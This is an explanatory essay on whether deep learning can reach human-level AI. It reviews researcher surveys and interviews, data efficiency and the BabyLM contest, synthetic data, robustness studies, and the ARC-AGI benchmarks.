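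The NLP researchers showed a weak form of Ford's division between supporters of deep learning and doubters. Those who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see recent models as steps towards AGI (a rank correlation of 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1) and less likely to think linguistic structure necessary (−0.38). But the pattern that best separated enthusiasts for scale from sceptics accounted for only 11.7 percent of the variation in the data.

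The strongest correlation between answers on different topics (0.43) was between the views that the field focuses too much on scale and that private firms have too much influence over the field. Some respondents may therefore have opposed scaling because of who could afford it rather than because they doubted it would work.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, later asked its members about AGI. AAAI (2025) published the results that March in a report by its president, Francesca Rossi, and 24 other researchers, including Etzioni and Russell from Ford's book. The survey was open to the society's whole community, and 475 people answered, about a fifth of them students. Sixty-seven percent gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19 percent gave corporate research. Rossi's introduction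 doesn't include the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it.

In the best-known result, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This may not be 76 percent of all 475 respondents, because they chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). About 160 people probably answered the questions on ethics and safety, since nearly all the percentages in that chapter are multiples of 1/160 (58.75 percent, for example, is 94 out of 160).

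People who choose to answer questions on a topic may have stronger opinions about it than those who don't. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI, warned readers about this bias in his own results. The small number of respondents would matter little if they had been chosen at random, since a figure of 76 percent from 160 people would then have a margin of error of about seven points.

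Company researchers could also hold quite different views without changing the headline result. They made up 19 percent of respondents, and 24 percent of answers to the AGI question did not call success unlikely. If company researchers made up the same share of those who answered that question, all of them could have been among the 24 percent. The survey is reasonable evidence that academics in AAAI's community doubted scaling, but hardly any evidence about the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. AAAI's community also includes specialists in logic, planning and search, who may be more likely to think that AI needs more than scale.

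Respondents also had doubts about pursuing AGI. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Teun van der Weij noted that 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23 percent preferred to pursue AGI directly. People who dislike a goal may judge the methods for reaching it more harshly, though these two figures can't show whether that happened here.

### How much the wording mattered

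Answers to the AAAI questions about symbolic AI can shift considerably with the wording. Of the roughly 260 people who answered on reasoning, 61.8 percent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. But only 23.7 percent thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4 percent thought its results must be guaranteed correct. The chapter's chairs attributed these low figures to the recent focus on generative AI and suggested that the field do more to explain the value of formal methods.

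It is also unclear what "half of the techniques" means. The published shares imply that respondents chose from options such as 25, 50 and 75 percent, and that 37 percent picked exactly 50. AlphaGeometry, for example, worked best with both its symbolic engine and its language model, but nobody could convert that result into a percentage of techniques. Some respondents may have picked 50 percent only to indicate that both kinds of technique matter.

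"Current approaches" is just as unclear. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's came out while the report was being prepared, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Some respondents could have counted them as a current approach, and others as the kind of new idea that current approaches lacked. AAAI's chapter on reasoning fits the second reading better, since it lists research on "large reasoning models" alongside neurosymbolic work as a response to the weaknesses of large pretrained models. Someone who read the question that way and answered "unlikely" may have meant only that larger pretraining runs wouldn't be enough, and the progress of reasoning models since then doesn't disprove that.

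Michael and colleagues had the same difficulty with the phrase "existing techniques". When they published in 2023, they wondered how much opinions had changed since the survey. They noted that training on more data had brought further gains, but that leading models also used new techniques such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles.

An answer of "unlikely" is also weak evidence of what else a person expects. Hassabis, Marcus and Sutskever might all have given that answer for quite different reasons, even though Hassabis expects AGI fairly soon. The 76 percent could include people who agree with any of them.

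Press reports made the result sound more specific than it was. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* turned it into a finding about one kind of system. Fortune (2025) presented it as support for LeCun, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". That inference is partly sound, because language models are among the current approaches, and anyone who thinks scaling them all will probably fail should think the same about scaling language models alone. But The Decoder's headline also left out scaling. Respondents could doubt that larger models would be enough and still expect language models to lead to AGI with new methods.

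TechSpot came closer when it wrote that researchers doubted the value of adding more computing power and data to current models. But "models" is narrower than "approaches", because a company can build a new model with an existing approach. TechSpot also reported the 76 percent as a share of all 475 respondents.

The figure is a year and a half old and predates GPT-5 and all the systems of 2026. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) announced a video discussion of AGI between Rossi, Russell and two other contributors to the report that December, but four people are too few to update the percentage. Nobody appears to have put the same question to a similar number of researchers since. The recurring surveys by AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute mainly ask when AI will reach certain abilities, not which methods will get it there.

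### Reasons behind the doubts

The chapters of the AAAI report give some reasons for doubt, though these come from the panel, not the survey. The chairs of the reasoning chapter wrote that large pretrained models produce plausible reasoning with no guarantee that it is correct. Mackworth argued that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers take for granted, and that a system can't learn to act just by watching video. V-JEPA 2 partly supports his point about video, since it needed recordings of a robot's movements as well as internet video before it could control an arm. But Mackworth saw no fundamental obstacle to building machines that act as capably as people.

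Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied researchers' reasons more systematically. She interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3, and published the results in 2021. She chose the experts for variety and didn't try to represent the field. Fifteen worked on machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were philosophers, mathematicians, psychologists, neuroscientists and an engineer. She asked what might stop deep learning from matching an average adult in the mental abilities that economically useful work requires.

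Cremer compiled a list of 40 limitations of deep learning from the experts' answers, which she published without their names. The limitations ranged from trouble with the rules of grammar to a lack of conscious perception. All 25 experts thought deep learning was useful, but they disagreed about whether these limitations called for new insights. The optimists thought more computation and gradual improvements might be enough, and that skills such as planning could emerge from larger systems. The pessimists, one of whom called the belief in continued progress "a form of religion", expected to need new ideas.

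Cremer then looked for issues that both sides used to support opposite conclusions. She found five:

- whether neural networks form abstract concepts
- whether the way they generalise is a reason for optimism
- whether they can learn compact causal explanations of the world
- whether planning will emerge if their environment is complex enough
- whether a system has to learn by intervening in the real world

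On generalisation, for example, optimists were impressed by how well trained networks handle new test examples, while pessimists pointed to how much extra data a network needs for each new feature. Pearl objects to deep learning mostly on causal explanations and intervention, and Marcus mostly on abstraction and generalisation.

The list is more useful than any count of opinions from 25 people. Most of them lived in or near London, Oxford, Cambridge or San Francisco, and Cremer preferred people who already knew the idea of human-level AI. She conducted and classified all the interviews herself. After publication, a reader on LessWrong objected that some of the quotations were already out of date. Cremer replied that neither side's position had depended on a few papers, and that some beliefs on both sides couldn't yet be tested. Language models now write grammatical sentences, so at least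 that limitation has largely gone, but researchers still argue about all five issues she identified.

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, tried to reach more ordinary researchers and interviewed 97 people in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them came from a random selection of submissions to two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. But the people who agreed to be interviewed weren't a random sample. Gates recalled a response rate usually below 5 percent, and thought those who responded were more likely to be friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the fee.

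Gates mainly wanted to know what researchers thought about risk, and the question about AGI didn't specify a method. In one version, Gates described the progress since 2012, said that it might continue or that researchers might need a new paradigm, and then asked whether very general systems would ever arrive "regardless of how we get there". At some point in the conversation, 75 percent of the researchers said such systems would arrive. This figure can't count as support for current methods, because a researcher who considered deep learning a dead end could have given the same answer. Those who thought AGI would never arrive most often explained that they couldn't see current progress leading to it.

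*Big Picture AI Safety*, a later set of 17 interviews with specialists in AI safety, covered methods more directly. Four of the specialists leaned towards the view that human-level AI would be quite different from the best systems of the time. One, Adam Gleave, argued that developers couldn't scale up language models indefinitely because they would eventually run out of training data. He thought there might be enough data to reach human-level AI, but if not, researchers would need a system that learns differently.

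Some of the researchers Gates interviewed had no settled opinion on whether AGI would happen. Nine of the thirty who said it would not also said, in the same interview, that it would.

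## Does deep learning need too much data?

The complaint that deep learning needs too much data can mean that people have to label the examples, that a system needs too many examples of each new task, or that it takes in far more data in total than a person does. A language model learns most of what it knows without labels, and after pretraining it can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples. But that pretraining requires more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes.

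The interviewees in Packt Publishing's 2018 book moved between these meanings. Bengio was talking about labels when he said that people might have to supply hundreds of millions of correct answers. Marcus called deep learning greedy because it needed so many examples for each task. His company, Geometric Intelligence, had tried to reduce that number, and he said its system could learn to recognise handwritten characters with half as much data. Andrew Ng met the same problem at Landing AI, which builds systems for established companies. When a client had only a small dataset, his engineers often combined deep learning with older image-processing tools.

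LeCun's driving example also concerns a new task. He compared a person who learns to drive with 15 hours of practice to a machine that drives off a cliff 10,000 times while learning. Ford suggested that this was an argument for simulators. LeCun replied that it also showed how different human learning is from pure trial and error. But he told Ford that a trained image network can learn to recognize cats from a few pictures, because engineers can retrain just a couple of its top layers.

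Hinton questioned the idea of a label. Somebody has to add the word "cat" to a photograph, but the next word of a text is already there and serves as the label. He thought a child wandering around a room learns in much the same way, by predicting what will happen and seeing whether it does.

### Labels

Large language models later learned in the way Hinton described. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion unlabelled tokens in 2020. A year later, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a system called CLIP on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them, which people had written for other readers and not as training labels. CLIP matched the ImageNet score of a well-known 2015 network that had learned from 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs, without training on any of those photographs.

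The next stage of training used labels again. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts and rank the model's answers to about 33,000. After training on this small amount of human feedback, a model with 1.3 billion weights gave answers that people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

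Developers have since handed some of this judging to other models, but they have also started to buy labels that are much harder to produce. Doctors, lawyers and programmers now write problems, solutions and marking schemes for AI companies. Mercor, which recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. Developers now use far fewer labels than Bengio's hundreds of millions, but each one costs more.

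### New tasks

In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that their network, GPT-3, could sometimes take on a new task without any change to its weights. For example, a user puts a few English words and their French translations in the prompt, then adds another English word for the model to translate. The researchers tested GPT-3 this way on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. With 32 examples per test, it scored 71.8 on average. BERT, an older model that had trained on about 125,000 examples from the same tests, scored 69. But GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

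Later models accept much longer prompts. In early 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of such a grammar book came from its example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar.

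The ARC puzzles, which François Chollet published in 2019, test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. GPT-3 solved none, but OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 percent in December 2024, and later models have done better. However, o3 had trained on some of the public puzzles, so it had seen this type of problem before.

Deep learning has also improved on small datasets, the problem Ng raised. For years, older statistical methods usually beat it on tables with a few thousand rows, such as patient records. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their network, TabPFN, beat those methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. They had pretrained it on about 100 million artificial tables, each generated by a made-up process of cause and effect. A user gives TabPFN the whole table, and it fills in the missing answers within seconds, without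 further training.

In all these cases, a few examples are enough because a great deal of general training came first. Researchers understand part of how this works in language models. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described small circuits, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "Kalamang" followed "speaks" earlier in the prompt, the model becomes more likely to produce "Kalamang" the next time it reaches "speaks". Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, note that these circuits appear only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. They had hoped to test models trained on 100 million words or fewer by putting instructions in the prompt, but models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from the prompt.

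Marcus's criticism therefore applies much more to a network trained from scratch than to a pretrained one. It also still applies to many physical skills. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had driven 10 billion miles in simulation and more than 10 million on real roads by mid-2019, the year before it opened a driverless service to the public. By comparison, a person who practises for 15 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 450 miles. V-JEPA 2, the robot system that LeCun worked on, needed far less robot data, but only after pretraining on a vast amount of video.

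### How much more text a model needs than a child

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) write in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. Few leading companies still publish the size of their training data, but Alibaba reported in May 2025 that its Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 27 trillion words.

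| Learner | Words | Multiple of a five-year-old's |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age five | 50 million | 1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | about 1 trillion | 21,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | about 27 trillion | 540,000 |

The gap has grown about 25-fold since Chinchilla because companies found that more text kept improving their models. But the comparison is unfair, since much of the extra text went into training Qwen3 to do things that five-year-olds can't, such as write computer programs and handle 119 languages and dialects.

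The count also leaves out what children learn without words. LeCun has estimated in lectures that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second. By this measure, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes, more than the 90 trillion bytes in 30 trillion tokens of text.

However, most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as it was a moment before, so most of the bytes add little information. Blind children receive none of this data and still learn to speak at close to the usual age, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words to learn grammar. It may still explain how they learn that a cup falls when you let go of it.

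A small experiment suggests how much a neural network can learn from one child's experience. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera that a child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right one about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It had no built-in knowledge of objects or language, but matching nouns to pictures is only a small part of what a two-year-old can do.

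### The BabyLM challenge

A fairer comparison is to train a network on about as many words as a child hears and then test its grammar. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in a contest called BabyLM. Entrants in the Strict track may use up to 100 million words, and those in the Strict-Small track up to 10 million. The organisers supply text, including speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles, but entrants can choose their own. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese for this year's contest.

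The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model they reviewed, GPT-BERT from 2024, scored 81 percent when trained on 10 million words and 86 percent when trained on 100 million. Individual people score only slightly higher, at a little under 90 percent. But that figure comes from 20 people who each judged only 335 pairs, and a majority vote among them would have scored 96 percent.

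Models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, you move the second "is" to the front. A learner who thought the first "is" always moves would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Linguists have long used this example to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, since they rarely hear sentences that would correct the mistake. Models trained on 100 million words or fewer did hardly better than chance on such questions, whatever kind of text they were trained on, and increasing the training text from 10 to 50 million words didn't help.

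They also learn little about the world. EWoK, another of the contest's tests, has models pick which of two sentences better fits everyday knowledge, so guessing scores 50 percent. By September 2026 the highest score in the Strict track was 59.5 percent, which *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reported for its own model. In 2021 Yian Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that their models learned most of the grammar they were tested on from 10 to 100 million words, but needed billions to acquire much common-sense knowledge.

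Progress in the contest has been uneven. Charpentier and colleagues received 32 models in 2025. In Strict-Small, the best entries raised the overall score from 37.4 to 42.3, on a scale that also rewards models for behaving like human readers and learners. In Strict, the best new entry scored 39.0, below the 43.5 of the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, as Bengio had recommended to Ford, but changes to the network or its training objective worked better.

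The word limits are also looser than they sound. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the size of a text from a model's exposure to it. A model that reads a thousand-word article ten times has seen a thousand words of text but had ten thousand words of exposure. The 2026 rules allow a Strict model a billion words of exposure, including such repeats, whereas a child hears most sentences only once.

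Some of the text also comes from much larger models. GPT-BERT's winning entry took a third of its training text from Cosmopedia, a collection of articles and stories written by a language model. *Qwenfant* (2026), which led the multilingual track when its developers submitted it, used a large pretrained model to shorten the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. It scored 11 points above the baseline. The larger model was presumably trained on trillions of words, so an entry like this can't show that 100 million words are enough.

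Bazin and colleagues found another sign that models don't learn as children do. Models trained on conversations with children scored about the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. If the models learned as children do, you would expect them to learn more from speech, because speech is the only language young children get.

### What happens when the text runs out

Apart from any comparison with children, the total amount of data matters because the supply of human writing is limited. The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. The 2024 revision forecast that sometime between 2026 and 2032, models would use about as much text as people have made public. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, but thought it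 could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are about an eighth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. If the largest datasets grew from there by a factor of 2.5 each year, they would reach that estimate in a little over two years, around the second half of 2027. The date is uncertain because a company that runs short of text can reuse what it has, produce more, or train on other kinds of data.

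Training a network on the same text more than once helps up to a point. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that four passes over the same text were almost as good as four times as much new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts that the benefit fades quickly after that. The network begins to memorize its training text, and its predictions on new text stop improving.

Developers can delay running out of text by using more computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined how to train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. Its method penalizes large weights much more heavily than usual, which makes memorizing the text harder, and averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The researchers estimated that with 200 million tokens, this method could match ordinary training on about five times as much text.

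*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that how many examples a network processes before each change to its weights also matters a great deal. The best settings can require so many changes, one after another, that training would take too long however many chips a company owned. All these experiments were small. The largest dataset in the 2026 study had 3 billion tokens, about one twelve-thousandth of Qwen3's, so it isn't clear that a leading company could get the same savings.

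### Synthetic data

In July 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training a model on text written by another model can do harm. They trained a model on text, trained a second on the first one's output, and continued for several generations. Rare facts and phrasings disappeared first, and eventually the output was nonsense. But in their main experiments, each generation replaced most or all of the original text. When Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it, the models didn't collapse.

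Rewriting human text can also help a model learn more from it. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a test from the development of its Kimi K2 model. It trained one version ten times on the same encyclopaedia text, and another once on each of ten rewordings of that text. The first answered 23.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, and the second 28.9 percent. The rewordings contained no new facts, but they made it harder for the network to rely on memorizing exact sentences.

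This helps developers get more out of existing knowledge. To go beyond it, they need a way to tell good synthetic text from bad, which is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

### Practice on problems that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produces its own training data, because the model learns from its own solutions after a checker marks them. DeepSeek's model improved at competition mathematics this way.

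Training can require surprisingly few problems. In April 2025 Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on a standard test rose from 36 to 73.6 percent, as much as when they used about 1,200 problems. Two months later Rulin Shao and colleagues gave random rewards to a larger model from the same family. It improved by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers, but random rewards did little for models from other families.

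Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out methods that the model had already learned in pretraining. Training on the single problem probably did much the same. These results show that a pretrained model needs few further examples, but they don't show that practice can replace the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Practice can sometimes replace human data, since AlphaGo Zero, unlike the original AlphaGo, learned Go without any human games. But a program can check perfectly who won a game of Go, and there is no such check for answers in medicine or history.

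Reinforcement learning also takes in information slowly. If a model solves half of its problems, a reward of "right" or "wrong" carries one bit of information. If it solves one in a hundred, the average falls to 0.08 bits, even though a single solution may take thousands of tokens to write. LeCun made this point in 2016 when he compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake that consists mostly of learning without labels. Companies can compensate by using more computation, as long as they have enough suitable problems.

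### Whether evolution gave people a head start

The comparison with children may be unfair because it ignores evolution. Marcus told Ford that genes provide a rich first draft of the brain, and that evolution took trillions of organisms and billions of years to produce it. If you count that experience as training data, a newborn has already had far more than any language model.

But the baby could have inherited very little of it. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. As the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019, that isn't nearly enough to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. The differences between human and chimpanzee DNA would fit in tens of megabytes, and most of them probably have nothing to do with language. Qwen3's training text would fill about 100 million megabytes.

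So evolution could have handed down a good way of learning and some starting expectations, such as those Elizabeth Spelke found in babies, but not anything like a library. That would explain much of the gap between children and language models. It would also mean that a fairly short set of instructions is enough to build a learner that needs only 50 million words, though nobody has yet found an equivalent for neural networks.

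Hinton mentioned that people also get a head start from being taught most of what they know, which others worked out over many years. That is true, but language models learn from the writing of those same people, so teaching doesn't explain why the models need so much more data.

Researchers have tried to give networks a small version of what evolution might have provided. In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues trained a network first on artificial strings with nested patterns, like brackets within brackets, and then on ordinary text. At a billion weights, the network needed a third less ordinary text to reach the same error as a normally trained one. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes a BabyLM entry that went through a similar first stage before training on English, Dutch and Chinese. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* points out that earlier studies hadn't explicitly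 compared this method with other uses of the same computation in each situation a developer might face, such as having scarce or plentiful text. Even if the saving of a third holds up, it is tiny compared with a gap of several hundred thousand times.

### Results that would settle the question

To test whether deep learning still needs human labels, a developer could train two assistants from the same pretrained model, one in the usual way and one without human rankings, expert solutions or marking schemes. If specialists who didn't know which was which found both equally useful, labels would be convenient but no longer necessary. If the assistant trained without labels did worse mainly in fields such as law and medicine, where no program can check the answers, deep learning would still depend on people, but mainly in those fields.

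To test whether a model can learn a new task, researchers need one that it can't have seen in training. They could invent a job, such as running the returns desk of an imaginary shop with its own odd rules, and give people and models the same ten worked examples. They should then test both again a month later, without the examples. A current language model might do well on the first day, but it would remember nothing of the job a month later unless somebody had retrained it or kept notes for it.

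The argument about total data would largely end if a neural network trained on 50 million words, in about one pass and without help from a larger model, could answer questions like the one about the hungry dog as well as a five-year-old. Several more years of failure at BabyLM would be weaker evidence that deep learning needs too much data, because someone could still find a better method. The case against deep learning would be stronger if a different kind of system learned from the same words and passed the same test while the best neural networks still failed.

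## Is deep learning confined to narrow tasks?

Critics have called AI systems "narrow" for three different faults. A system may lack breadth and do only one kind of job, such as labeling photographs but not translating letters. It may lack robustness and do its job only in familiar conditions, failing when somebody moves the camera. Or it may lack adaptability, handling everything that resembles its training examples but failing on a new kind of problem. A system can have one of these qualities without the others, just as a pocket calculator is very robust but has almost no breadth.

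Neural networks can handle a much wider range of tasks than they could in 2018. They have also become much better at solving unfamiliar problems on a computer screen, though they were still failing badly at these in the spring of 2026. They are still weak at physical tasks in unfamiliar kitchens.

### One network for many tasks

When Li said that deep learning covered only a narrow sliver of intelligence, she was thinking of systems that label data. She also told Ford, in the Packt Publishing interviews, that AI and AGI lie on one continuum and that AI would become less narrow as researchers moved beyond labelled data, which is roughly what happened.

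Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research and whom Ford also interviewed, wanted a single model to replace the separate networks that companies trained for each job. In a 2021 essay about a planned system called Pathways, he wrote that Google would train one model to do thousands or millions of things. He compared training a new network for each job to forgetting how to balance and leap every time you learned a new skill, such as jumping rope.

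DeepMind tried something similar in May 2022 with Gato, a single network of 1.2 billion weights that could play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on recorded examples of 604 tasks, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of them. This breadth was impressive, but DeepMind had supplied examples of nearly every task.

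Language models became broad in a different way. People describe an enormous range of tasks in writing, so a network that learns to predict text learns parts of many tasks at once, without anyone having to list them in advance. As far as breadth is concerned, the 2018 criticism no longer applies to the best systems.

### What happened when the paddle moved

Marcus's best-known example of poor robustness was Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. He told Ford that a DeepMind program seemed to have learned to break through the wall and trap the ball above it. But if you moved the paddle up three pixels, he said, the whole system would break.

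Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment behind this claim at Vicarious, a company with a rival method to promote. In *Schema Networks*, they used A3C, a DeepMind training method, to teach networks a custom version of Breakout. They then changed the game, in one case raising the paddle by "a few pixels", and gave the networks no further training.

Their own system, the Schema Network, learned small rules of cause and effect, such as what a ball does when it meets a wall. It then worked backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The Schema Network received a list of objects and their positions, so the researchers also gave one version of A3C extra information about objects. The table shows average scores.

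| Version of the game | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle raised | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A3C scored poorly, but we can't tell how far its performance fell, because Kansky and colleagues gave no score for it on the standard game. They had trained it on only 200,000 frames, whereas DeepMind's Atari player of 2015 had learned from about 50 million, so Vicarious never tested the superhuman player that Marcus and Ford had in mind. A3C's scores with the raised paddle averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 20, so it must have played some games fairly well.

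Later work confirmed the weakness and showed that more varied training can reduce it. Training with only one paddle height doesn't teach a network to ignore height. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game that can generate as many levels as a researcher wants. Networks trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels rose, though a small gap remained even at 16,000.

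But varied training helps only if someone thinks of the right variations. Engineers can move the paddle during training if they expect it to move, but they can't anticipate everything a robot will meet in an unfamiliar house.

### Brooks on performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* that people who see a machine perform a task wrongly assume it has the related abilities a person would have. If a person can describe a photograph of a baby with a stuffed toy, you can safely assume they could also point to the baby and would know roughly how to pick it up. An image labeller of the time might produce the right caption, but a collage of baby parts could have fooled it. It also couldn't mark exactly where the baby was, so it would have been useless for telling a robot where to hold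 a bottle.

His other example was chess, where programs that run on a laptop beat every human player. These programs can't explain a good move in general terms, and they can teach a beginner only by playing against them. He also told Ford that AlphaGo had no notion of what a game is or that people exist. He called every AI program of 2018 "an idiot savant living in a sea of now", because none of them had any experience of one day following another.

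Several of these examples are out of date. Vision networks can now outline the baby precisely, and a language model can explain a chess opening to a beginner, although it may make mistakes. The warning is still useful because a test score also measures performance on a specific task. A model that passes a medical exam has shown that it can answer exam questions, but inferring that it could also run a clinic relies on what we know about human doctors.

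On his website, Brooks adds that most successful AI systems have a person in the loop who handles the difficult cases. This makes it hard to judge a system's competence from its commercial success. For example, a programmer may find a coding tool excellent even while correcting one in five of its suggestions.

### Etzioni's stepping stones

Etzioni told Ford which achievements would persuade him that AI had entered a different stage, calling them canaries in the coal mine. He chose them in 2018, so they are a fairer test than a list drawn up today would be.

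One was a program that could do very different things, such as use language, see, play board games and cross the street. By late 2026 developers had achieved most of this, but nobody appears to have shown one system doing everything on the list. A single language model can discuss a photograph and play chess, though much less well than a specialised chess program. Google has adapted its Gemini models to control robot arms. Driverless cars deal with streets every day, but their software is built for driving.

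Etzioni also wanted a program that could learn from a single example. People who have seen a new object once can recognise it later, even in poor light or half hidden. He said machines couldn't do this, but they already could with faces. In 2015 Google researchers described FaceNet, which determined whether two photographs showed the same person with 99.63 percent accuracy on a standard test. A system like that needs only one photograph of a new employee to recognise them at the door. Networks with broad pretraining can now do much the same with many other objects. But one demonstration is rarely enough to teach a robot a new physical skill, so this stepping stone has been partly reached.

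The last was an AI system with a body that could make a copy of itself. Copying the software wouldn't count, since that was already easy in 2018. Nothing has come close. The RepRap, a 3D printer from 2008, can print many of its own plastic parts, but a person has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble it. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues used a computer to design clumps of frog cells that push loose cells into new clumps, but the clumps contain no AI.

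This failure is weak evidence of narrowness, because copying a robot takes mines, chip factories and thousands of specialists, and no individual person could do it either. Bacteria copy themselves without being intelligent. Ford suggested a better sign, the ability to use knowledge in a real situation that nobody had anticipated, and Etzioni readily agreed.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

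François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure adaptability, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has twice released harder versions. The first of these, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Its puzzles use the same coloured grids as the original, but they take people about five minutes on average instead of thirty seconds. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a best AI score of 3 percent as of that May and treats scores below 5 percent as probably noise. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77.1 percent.

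The foundation doubts that all of this improvement came from greater adaptability. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. New puzzles would then resemble ones the model had already trained on. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as plain numbers. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC. This shows that the model had been trained on ARC data, but not how much that raised its score.

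ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and receives no instructions. It has to work out what the keys do, what the aim is and how to achieve it. The foundation kept letters, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games, and made sure random key presses would almost never finish a level.

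The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a person who did fairly well needed h actions to finish a level and the model needed a, the model's score for that level is

(h ÷ a)²

with a small bonus for beating the person. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

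At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Such a low score doesn't necessarily mean total failure, because a model that finished only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as a human, would have scored just 0.7 percent. The foundation says people can solve all the games, meaning that some people can solve each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered any game that at least two of them finished, so a typical person might fail quite a few.

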